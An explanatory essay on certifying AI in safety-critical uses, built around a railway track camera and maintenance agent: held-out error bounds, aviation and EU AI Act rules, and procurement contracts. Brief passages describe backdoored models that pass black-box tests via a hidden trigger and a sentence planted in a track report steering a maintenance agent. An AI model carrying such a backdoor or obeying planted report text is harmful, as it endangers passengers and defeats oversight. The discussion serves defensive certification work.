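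Repeated testing is harder to detect from outside. As calculated in the previous section, a system that is slightly too unreliable has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests with δ = 0.05. Two rules together would prevent this. The vendor would have to register each test before running it, and a third party would have to keep the test cases secret. Secrecy would also stop the vendor from training the classifier on them.

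If the third party reveals only that a version failed, not which cases it failed on, the vendor learns almost nothing it can use to tune the next version. The correction for comparing several versions then still works, even though the vendor is reacting to results. Suppose the vendor may try up to 20 versions and must stop at the first pass. The only result it can see before then is a failure, so its versions might as well have been on a fixed list from the start. A claim of 1 in 1,000 would need about 6,000 failure-free cases instead of 3,000. That is affordable, but the people who have to fix the product would lack useful information about its failures. The third party could instead release the failed cases and replace the whole test set, which costs more but probably makes the railway safer.

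A vendor may also pass the test honestly and then change the product. Levy and Perl would require a new test after any material update, but vendors could dispute which updates are material. A stricter rule would put a checksum, a short code calculated from the software and weights, on the form and void the certificate when the checksum changed. The railway could verify the checksum itself, because the classifier runs on its trains. For a language model on the vendor's servers, it would have to rely on the vendor or an auditor. The stricter rule would also delay repairs, because a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault would need thousands of new obstacle cases before it could ship a certified correction. The authority should therefore allow provisional use of a repaired version, perhaps at lower speeds.

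Errors in the certifying software are easier to deal with. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier programs for certifying one family of networks could issue false certificates, and that attackers could exploit this. They wrote a replacement and proved that its code meets its specification. An authority could require a verified program where one exists.

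No improvement in random sampling will account for an attacker who looks for the rare failures. PROSAC bounds the success rate of the attacks it includes, and a verifier can rule out every attack within a small radius of an input, but neither produces a bound for an obstacle under a tarpaulin.

Black-box testing also cannot rule out a backdoor. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this by taking a sound model and making a copy that also responds to a feature absent from all the test data. For the camera, the feature might be a particular sticker. The two models give the same output on every test case, so any accuracy figure or bound calculated from those outputs is also the same. Once the camera is in use, anyone who knows about the sticker can make the copy fail. The result is close to obvious, since a sample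 cannot reveal a response to something it doesn't contain, but it undercuts a main attraction of Levy and Perl's scheme, which is that the examiner never has to look inside the model. Even an examiner with access to the weights might not find the backdoor.

### Which bound should the law require?

Requiring training-set bounds would be a mistake. As the previous section showed, these bounds can penalise the more accurate model, which would give vendors a reason to sell the more compressible one.

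Such bounds are also hard to check. An outsider would need the training data, the starting model and the method for describing the result, and evidence that the vendor fixed the last two before it saw the data. Otherwise, a vendor could try many methods and disclose only the one that gave the best figure. Depositing the method with a third party before training would stop this, but most buyers still couldn't repeat the calculation. The bound would also apply only to new cases like those in the training data, and the railway's lines might not resemble them at all. A vendor with very little labelled data might reasonably offer a bound, but disclosing one should not be compulsory.

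Held-out bounds do much better. The examiner needs only a fixed product, a set of cases and a definition of failure, the calculation fits on one line, and a sceptical buyer can repeat the test with new cases. Most of the remedies above work for a held-out bound on a classifier, although they require more than disclosure. If the vendor chooses the cases, defines failure and runs the test alone, publishing ε and δ adds precision but little evidence, so a useful law would have to regulate the test as well as the announcement of its result.

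### A form for the track camera

The form below shows what the railway's vendor might disclose under such a law. The entries are imaginary, but the limits are calculated from the counts. The law allows five attempts, so each attempt uses δ = 0.01, which keeps each claim's overall chance of error at 5% or less.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Track classifier, version 4.2, with a checksum of its software and weights |
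| Operational domain | One named camera model; speeds up to 100 km/h; day and night; rain, and fog with visibility above 200 metres; no snow |
| Source of cases | Drawn by the examiner from a mixture set by the authority; never shown to the vendor |
| Registration | Registered before testing; second of five permitted attempts |
| Missed obstacles | 2 in 3,000 separate encounters; true rate at most 0.28% (permitted: 0.3%) |
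| False alarms | 3 in 20,000 one-minute clips from separate journeys; true rate at most 0.05% (permitted: 0.1%) |
| Attacks tested | Two named programs with full access to the weights; Euclidean r = 0.5 |
| Attack results | 61 of 1,000 correctly labelled frames changed by either program; true rate at most 8.1% for these attacks |
| Not covered | Disguised obstacles, other attacks, backdoors, snow, other cameras |
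| Expiry | After 12 months, or on any change to the checksum, camera or domain |

The row for missed obstacles would be the most expensive to fill in. Few railways have records of 3,000 separate obstacles, so the examiner would probably have to stage many of them. Staged obstacles may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the form should give the number of staged cases. The row for false alarms needs only ordinary footage.

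With a limit of 0.28%, the classifier might miss about 1 obstacle in 360. That could be acceptable in a system that assists a driver, but it would be alarming in one that replaces the driver. The form doesn't establish which limit is right, but it requires the authority to choose one publicly.

For the maintenance agent, the vendor could complete some of the same rows. It could list the channels that reports arrive through and the orders the agent may issue. It could also give a held-out bound for honest reports if the definition of failure were narrow enough for railway engineers to agree on. That definition could probably be "a report of a cracked rail didn't lead to an inspection", but not "the agent responded unreasonably", because two engineers could disagree about whether the same order was reasonable. The checksum would have to come from whoever runs the underlying language model,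 and the railway couldn't verify it.

The row for small changes would be nearly useless. Zargarbashi and colleagues tried their method on a language model that sorts news stories into four topics. It approved 71% of stories against the insertion of one token but only 4.5% against the insertion of five, and an attacker who writes a whole report can insert as many as they like. In AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), Chen Feng, who worked on PROSAC, said the team still wanted to build a comparable framework for language models. In the row for attacks, the vendor could enter the number of attempts and successes in each scenario that a red team had tried. It could not honestly enter a value of ε, because attackers will not draw their reports at random from any distribution the examiner can sample.

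## What would certifying a critical AI system involve?

The railway would learn from the vendor's completed form how often the track camera misses obstacles, but somebody would still have to decide whether trains may rely on the camera. Certification is that decision and the work that justifies it. The aviation industry has long experience certifying software that could kill people, and the EU's AI Act extends European product certification to many kinds of AI. Neither has yet produced a finished procedure for a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft or derail a train.

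### How one in a billion becomes a list of tasks

Regulators allow each type of catastrophic failure in a large passenger aircraft to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They based this limit on a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

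ARP4754, an engineering guideline, describes how a manufacturer works down from such targets. The manufacturer's engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and classify the worst effect. They then divide the functions among pieces of equipment and software. Each piece of software gets a level from A to E, depending on the worst failure it could contribute to, with E for software that cannot affect safety. The last column of the table gives the position of neural networks in a draft aviation standard for machine learning.

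| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | Not covered |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Not covered |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Covered |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | Covered |

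Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware because parts break at rates they can measure. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out, but a bug causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Two computers running the same program have the same bug, so adding the second doesn't protect against it.

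Testing can't establish the rate either. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, with δ = 0.05, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without a failure.

DO-178, the standard for airborne software, therefore requires evidence of how the developers wrote and checked the program rather than a measured failure rate. Higher levels require more evidence. At level A, the developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and people who didn't write the code must do much of the checking. The tests must also exercise the program's logic. For example, if the program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the result.

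Nobody can derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from these tasks, but regulators accept level A work as good enough for a function with that target. The record mostly supports them. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But this depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous because it let a faulty sensor reading trigger repeated nose-down commands.

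### Certifying software that nobody wrote

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, explains why the usual evidence means little for a neural network. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Tests of the program's logic become trivial because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

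The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by extending the process to cover data and training, an extension it calls learning assurance. The applicant defines the operational domain and shows that the data cover it. The applicant also keeps records that connect the raw data to the finished model, tests the model on independent data, and shows that moving it to the aircraft's computer hasn't changed its behaviour. The model must stop learning before it enters service.

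One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data its developers had. EASA commissioned a study of whether applicants could meet such objectives. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested the bounds on aviation applications, including transcription of air traffic control speech, detection of damage in photographs of aircraft, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. For some measures based on the size of a network's weights, better scores tended to go with worse results on new data.

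A held-out bound, which doesn't depend on the network's size, would be more useful to EASA. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and an analysis of the errors. They also ask how the errors of a 95% accurate model are distributed. A damage detector that misses 5% of all dents is very different from one that finds every dent but misses most lightning strikes. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives, so applicants choose their own.

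The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Collins Aerospace, where one of the three engineers works, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D. Collins described the network's domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how Collins would show compliance. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only one part of a larger system.

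Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft standard for machine learning focuses on development and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants evidence of the network's expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the intended domain. This reverses the logic of DO-178, under which regulators rely on the development process for ordinary software because they can't measure its failure rate. The process reveals less about a network, so regulators have to rely more on measurement.

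That probably helps explain why regulators are starting with the less critical levels. At level C, the allowed failure rate for the whole function is 1 in 100,000 hours, which would take about 300,000 failure-free hours to support. A thousand aircraft could collect those hours in a month by running the network in the background for ten hours a day, but no such test is possible for level A.

### Aviation's rules in December 2026

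EASA can already approve a neural network by writing a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature the existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) requires an applicant to meet every applicable objective in the agency's guidance, and the objectives depend on how critical the system is.

General rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a further proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance for consultation, and the consultation closed in August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and of systems that operate with no human present.

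The joint standard from the American and European aviation standards bodies (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) is also late. Their committee has existed since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, and that there is no agreement on how to certify them.

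### Article 15 and its undefined terms

The AI Act regulates the system as sold, including its sensors, software and backup arrangements, whereas most robustness research covers only the model. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component and then of the whole system. For the track camera, this would include the lens heater and the connection to the brakes.

The article is vague about how robust the system must be. It requires an "appropriate level" of robustness in one paragraph and a system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in another. Nolte and colleagues think the second phrase explains the first. But the provider may also weigh robustness against other requirements, take account of the state of the art, and leave an "acceptable" residual risk. A vendor could use this wording to defend either a miss rate of 1 in 100 or one of 1 in 10,000.

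Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that legislators chose a slightly lower standard for attacks because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. The article names several kinds of attack that the provider must address where appropriate, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. It also lists "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning.

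The Act requires a system to perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle" but defines neither word. A classifier's accuracy will vary a little from month to month, and the Act doesn't state how much variation is too much, or whether the lifecycle includes development.

It also lets the provider choose how to measure accuracy. That choice affects robustness too, which researchers often measure as the drop in accuracy when they disturb the inputs. A classifier that falls from 60% to 59% would appear more robust than one that falls from 99% to 95%, even though the second would still be far more accurate and a better choice for a railway. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to settle such questions.

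### Who assesses the system

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out when the maker of a high-risk system may assess it and when an outside assessor, called a notified body, must do so. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and also treats AI in certain regulated products as high-risk.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the maker fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
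| Biometric systems, if it didn't or no such standards exist | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking | The maker |
| Certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires, which is a notified body for many riskier products |
| Aircraft, trains and cars | The authorities and assessors under each sector's own law |

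A maker that assesses its own system checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. For most of the listed uses, the conformity assessment doesn't require a third party to test or audit the product before sale, so a buyer who wants a third-party audit has to ask for it separately. Assessment by a notified body doesn't guarantee quality, since such bodies have missed serious faults in other products.

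If the track camera is a safety component of a train, it falls into the last row, and Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain rules under EU railway law, as Article 108 requires for aviation. The maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure covers road traffic, digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but omits railways.

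### Standards that are not ready

A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Commission originally asked the European standards organisations to finish these standards by 30 April 2025. The draft on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, and the one on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. In December 2025, *Companies developing compliance with requirements*, a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, still described prEN 18229-2 as under development.

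The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A buyer who wants the protection sooner can write the requirements and a date into the contract.

Even a finished standard may not specify an acceptable failure rate, because it has to cover both exam-marking software and systems that control industrial equipment, and one rate can hardly suit both. The maker will probably still have to choose a threshold and defend it.

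The Spanish guide isn't binding, but it shows what a supervisor might expect in the meantime. One of its examples is a system that sorts complaints into true and false. The tester selects equal numbers of each, changes 5% of the words in each complaint at random, and checks whether the system's answers stay the same. The guide treats dismissing a true complaint as the more serious error. It also says that local tests like this guarantee nothing about other complaints, and recommends making them as extensive as possible.

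The guide emphasizes safe failure. AESIA expects a system to detect when it is operating outside its intended domain and to be able to stop in a controlled way if its robustness can't be ensured. Stopping is easier to arrange for complaint-sorting software than for an aircraft in flight. A train is in between, since it can stop, but not quickly.

### Taking the track camera through certification

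Aviation and the AI Act have different starting points, but a workable certification scheme for either involves the same steps. Somebody has to define the domain, threat model, required property and threshold, then collect evidence, appoint an assessor, monitor the system in service and decide when a change requires a new certificate.

**Domain and property.** The form the vendor filled in covered speeds up to 100 km/h and fog with visibility above 200 metres. A certifier would check whether a train operating within these limits can stop before it reaches an obstacle. A train that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Tests of the classifier alone would not reveal this problem, because even a perfect classifier would report the obstacle too late in the thickest permitted fog. The railway would have to limit speed to less than 60 km/h when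 visibility is 200 metres, and the train would need a way to measure visibility.

**Threat model.** If the railway authenticates the video signal, the threat model can leave out attackers who alter pixels on the way to the classifier. It should still include people who disguise objects on the track, and anyone at the vendor or its suppliers who could tamper with the training data. The certifier should record which threats the railway has chosen to accept, because readers of the test report might otherwise mistake an untested attack for an oversight.

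**Threshold.** Suppose obstacles large enough to derail a train turn up once in 100,000 operating hours, every missed obstacle causes a derailment, and the authority tolerates one such derailment in a billion hours. The railway can then miss at most 1 obstacle in 10,000. The form established an upper limit on the miss rate of only about 1 in 360, which is 28 times too high. The railway could fence the line to reduce the number of obstacles, or fit a second detector that catches at least 27 of every 28 obstacles the camera misses. It could also keep a driver in charge and use the camera only to assist.

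**Evidence.** The certifier would want the held-out test and the attack tests from the form, along with records of where the data came from and how the vendor trained the model. It would also want trials on a real train, because a correct label is useless if the warning reaches the brakes two seconds late.

The assessor has to understand both railways and machine learning, and few organisations are strong in both. A railway specialist would notice the braking distance but might accept a test set that the vendor had used for tuning. A machine-learning specialist might reject the test set but overlook the braking distance. A joint team seems the obvious solution, provided one person signs for the whole assessment.

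In its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask what they can review themselves, what may need an independent assessment, and what documents, test evidence and audit access they need. A regulator should settle these questions before the vendor starts work, since it may be impossible to reconstruct a dataset's history afterwards.

**Monitoring.** False alarms are easy to count in service. The test produced 3 in 20,000 one-minute clips, so a fleet that runs for 10,000 hours a month should produce about 90. If the count rises to 200, something has changed, perhaps the lenses or the weather. A fall to 20 is also a reason to investigate, because the classifier may have become less sensitive. Missed obstacles are harder to count because the system doesn't record them. The railway could save the video whenever a driver brakes sharply and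 check whether the system had raised an alarm.

**Changes.** In EASA's scheme, a change to the computer that runs the model triggers an analysis of which objectives the applicant must meet again, even if the weights stay the same. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Railway regulators could similarly approve an update procedure in advance, such as adding new snow images and repeating a fixed test, though the test would need fresh cases each time.

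### Can a test predict how a neural network will behave?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that certification by testing cannot work for deep learning, because tests can support regulation only if a causal theory connects the tested cases to the untested ones. If a car withstands a crash at 50 km/h, a regulator can infer that it will withstand slower crashes, because Newton's second law implies a smaller force. Pharmacology gives researchers a reason to include patients of different weights in a drug trial. For a neural network, nobody knows which features of the input matter, and therefore which cases to test.

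Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. Every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", and no safe request does. A model that learned only to refuse requests containing "help" would get a perfect score, but would explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked for "instructions" without saying "help". They cite similar behaviour in real models, including one that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the phrase "Do you see a". They conclude that no benchmark, however large, can be known to indicate future behaviour.

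This goes too far, because a held-out bound requires only that the test cases be a random draw from the cases the model will meet, not a theory of how the model works. Unless dangerous requests without the word "help" were extremely rare, a large random sample of real requests would very probably include some, and the toy would fail. Drug trials also depend less on causal theory than the comparison suggests. Randomly assigning patients to a drug can show that it helps, and doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation of how it works.

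Stanovsky and colleagues consider more representative benchmarks, but object that developers will keep modifying a model until it passes, which leads to overfitting even when the test is hidden. Registered tests, a limit on attempts and fresh cases can control this danger. Gadi Perl, a co-author of the paper, has since proposed statistical certificates with Natan Levy, though they still cite the earlier paper's warning that unsafe systems can pass benchmarks.

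The objection is much stronger when conditions change, because a random sample represents only the conditions it was drawn from. An engineer can use physics to predict the outcome of a crash at a speed nobody tested. But if the track camera works in light rain and in heavy rain, no comparable law guarantees that it will work in moderate rain, or when a new type of signal lamp reflects off wet rails.

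One way to deal with this is to make the domain small enough to check completely. A talk from Collins Aerospace, hosted by the software company MathWorks, describes a method for networks with a few inputs, each within known limits. Engineers divide the input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one, using smaller regions where necessary. If every proof succeeds, the proofs cover every input in the domain. This could work for a function that recommends cruising altitudes, but not for a camera with 150,528 values per frame. Limiting the camera system to a fixed route and a single camera model would make unexpected inputs less common but wouldn't rule them out.

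Another remedy is to add a fallback that engineers do understand. Suppose the railway fits a laser scanner to catch the obstacles that the camera misses. To prove by testing alone that the scanner catches 27 out of 28 of these, an examiner would need to see it catch about 84 of them without a failure. Since the camera misses one obstacle in 360, finding that many misses would take about 30,000 obstacles. Testing the two devices together against the target of 1 in 10,000 would take just as many, so the scanner doesn't save any testing.

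Knowing why each device fails reduces the testing needed. The camera may miss a grey boulder on grey ballast because the contrast is too low. The scanner measures distance with pulses of light, so low contrast shouldn't affect it. If the examiner can establish that the two fail for unrelated reasons, 84 ordinary obstacles are enough to test the scanner. Thick fog can blind both devices, however, so the railway would still have to slow its trains in fog. The causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues ask for is therefore available for parts of the system, but not for the neural network.

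Monitoring can also reveal that conditions have changed, but it works best for frequent, minor failures and is too late if the first sign of trouble is a derailment. The railway could run the camera for a year with the driver in full control and compare its reports with what the driver saw. This would provide evidence from real journeys without putting passengers at risk, though those journeys would include few obstacles.

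Stanovsky and colleagues would go further and require active human oversight of deep learning in every high-risk use, however well it did in tests. Aviation's current position is similar in practice, since the FAA's first example is a function that only advises the pilot. But a human supervisor must be able to notice the machine's mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues worry that operators will become a "rubber stamp", and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. A driver who has seen the camera report hundreds of obstacles correctly may stop looking for the one it misses. A certifier should therefore test the driver and the camera together, and compare how many obstacles they miss with how many drivers miss on their own.

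## What can a buyer require in a procurement contract?

A contract can require a vendor to hand over the evidence a certifier would want about the track camera, even where no law does. The buyer may ask for almost anything lawful, from a maximum miss rate to an inspection of the vendor's offices. Government contract terms are the easiest to study because governments publish them.

### What US agencies must ask for

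The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues memos that federal agencies must follow, and the agencies then bind vendors by contract. OMB's main memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers all AI except national-security systems, the intelligence agencies' purchases and common commercial products that happen to contain some AI. It applies to contracts that agencies have put out to bid since the end of September 2025.

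Agencies must test competing systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system in use, and the rules for this evaluation would satisfy several of the assumptions behind a held-out bound. The agency defines the test data, keeps them from the vendor, and makes them as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. The vendor must allow enough access and time for the tests. An agency may let the vendor run them, but it must supervise closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

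OMB's memo doesn't set a pass mark or call for an outside assessor. The agency itself carries out what the memo calls "independent evaluation," which makes it a second-party review. OMB also encourages agencies, but doesn't oblige them, to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one falls short.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect human life, critical infrastructure or public safety. The railway's camera would very likely qualify if a federal agency bought it. Contracts for these systems must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in a companion memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). An agency must pause or stop using a system that doesn't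 comply, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

In December 2025, OMB added rules for large language models in the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must request the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for information such as the results of the vendor's bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. All of this information comes from the vendor. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

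This second memo implements an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so it concerns truthfulness and political neutrality and says almost nothing about resistance to attack. But it says agencies should make its requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. OMB recommends no penalty as specific for a system that fails its performance tests. An agency that wanted the same power over the vendor of a camera that missed obstacles would have to write the term itself.

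### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government buy through. After two drafts and more than 75 comments on the second, it issued a standard clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition regulation that remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data pass through it. It would cover the maintenance agent but not the track camera.

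The table lists the clause's main duties, drawn from Will, the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

| Event | What the contractor owes the agency | Deadline or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A change materially weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Notice | 7 days after identifying the change |
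| The contractor materially violates the clause | Notice | 72 hours |
| The contractor replaces or retires a model | Access to the successor alongside the old model | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one; "reasonable efforts" |
| Another company retires the underlying model | Notice, then access to the successor when available | 5 business days for the notice; best efforts for the access |
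| The agency wants to run its own benchmarks | Tools for testing the system as its users have it | Best efforts |
| The contract ends | Deletion of government data and of models trained on them, with written proof | Unless the agency directs otherwise in writing |

The agency may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the June draft as allowing these assessments without warning and with undisclosed benchmarks. Keeping test cases secret is good practice, but a secret pass mark would be harder to defend because the vendor couldn't know what it had promised to deliver.

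Several of these duties are weaker than they look. The vendor has seven days to give notice after it identifies a change, so a railway under this clause might use a weakened agent for weeks before the vendor notices the change and reports it. Zava also warns against reading "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee of access. The right to test the system as users have it is still valuable, because a test of the model alone would leave out the agent's tools, permissions and filters.

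### Defence, California, Europe and Britain

The Pentagon has its own purchasing rules, and in October 2026 it issued guidance on applying the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles to its AI purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its work on security requirements has moved more slowly. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress instructed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering threats such as tampered training data and stolen models, and to add it to its contract rules. The instruction does not bind a vendor until the framework appears in a contract.

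California requires bidders for state contracts to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and state agencies use the disclosures to assess the risk. The EU's model contract clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers updated in 2025, come much closer to what the railway needs. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises by the supplier and gives the buyer a right to audit. A town council can therefore use them to get much of the Act's protection before the postponed deadlines. But the clauses are voluntary, and the buyer must specify how accurate and robust the system has to be. Britain's guidance advises departments to plan for testing and monitoring before they buy, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

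| Terms | Tests | Robustness threshold | Outside assessor | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's acquisition memo | By the agency, or by the vendor under supervision | None | Not required | Binds agencies |
| OMB's neutrality memo | By the vendor | None | Not required | Binds agencies until December 2027 |
| GSA's clause | By the agency, if it chooses | None | Not required | Binds contractors whose contracts include it |
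| California's disclosure rules | Disclosure by the bidder | None | Not required | Binds state agencies and bidders |
| EU model clauses | By the supplier, with a right of audit | For the parties to fill in | If the buyer appoints one | Voluntary |
| UK guidance | Recommended | None | Not required | Advice |

The threshold column is empty because one document has to cover very different systems, which is also why Europe's technical standards may not set a failure rate. A buyer with one camera and one railway line doesn't have this problem, so it can set a threshold.

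### Two schemes that already require outsiders

The US government makes outside assessment of computer security a condition of sale. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that hold federal data, including most language models that an agency uses over the internet. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information.

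Under FedRAMP's traditional route, a cloud provider documents how it meets a catalogue of security controls, such as encryption, access rules and incident response. Low-risk services must meet 156 controls, moderate-risk services 323 and high-risk services 410. The provider hires an assessor that an independent body has accredited to an international standard for inspection bodies. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, scans the system and, at the two upper levels, tries to break in. An agency official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, so the provider doesn't have to pay for a new one each time. Providers have reported spending from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars, and approval often used to take a year or more. In 2025 GSA, which runs the programme, began a faster route called 20x that replaces much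 of the paperwork with automated evidence.

CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, a company checks itself against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and for most Level 2 contracts an outside organisation must check them every three years. At Level 3, the Pentagon's own assessors check the company against 24 more. A private body called the Cyber AB accredits the outside organisations, which may not assess a company they have helped to prepare. A company that meets at least 80% of the Level 2 requirements, including certain critical ones, can get a conditional certificate and then has 180 days to meet the rest. A senior official at the company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

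The Pentagon started putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled outside certification at the second level to become a general condition of new contracts a year later. It estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need this certificate. Renewing them all every three years takes about 25,500 assessments a year, which would require more than 500 teams if each finished one a week for 50 weeks a year. When assessors are scarce, companies have to wait, and a company can lose a contract because it hasn't been assessed yet.

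Neither scheme covers what a model does. A FedRAMP assessor would find out who can log in to the server that runs the maintenance agent, but not how often a sentence planted in a track report makes the agent mark a fault as repaired. CMMC covers the protection of the Pentagon's information on a contractor's computers, not the product the contractor sells. A vendor could hold both certificates and still sell a camera system that fails to detect a boulder. The certificates are still relevant to the railway, because a thief who copies the classifier's weights can practise attacks on them, and an intruder could replace the weights. The schemes also show that a government can make tens of thousands of companies accept outside assessment if it publishes a fixed list of what the assessors will check.

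### When a vendor breaks its promises

A federal contractor that lies about its security can owe far more than the cost of fixing the problem. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An insider who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the proceeds.

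MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle such a case. In 2021 it had reported a score of 104 for one of its systems on the 110 requirements that CMMC now checks, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company's own figure was 246 points too high, which is a good argument for outside assessment. The buyer should also see the assessor's report directly, because the consultant's report went only to MORSECORP.

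The Act punishes dishonesty, so it doesn't cover a bad product that the vendor described honestly. Numerical promises help here too, because a court could hardly find a claim of "industry-leading robustness" false. The false statement must also be material, which roughly means that it would have mattered to the government's decision to pay. A contract that makes a requirement material to payment, as OMB recommends for political neutrality, helps to prove this but doesn't settle it. The Act protects only government money, so a private railway would have to rely on a warranty and the ordinary law of contract and fraud.

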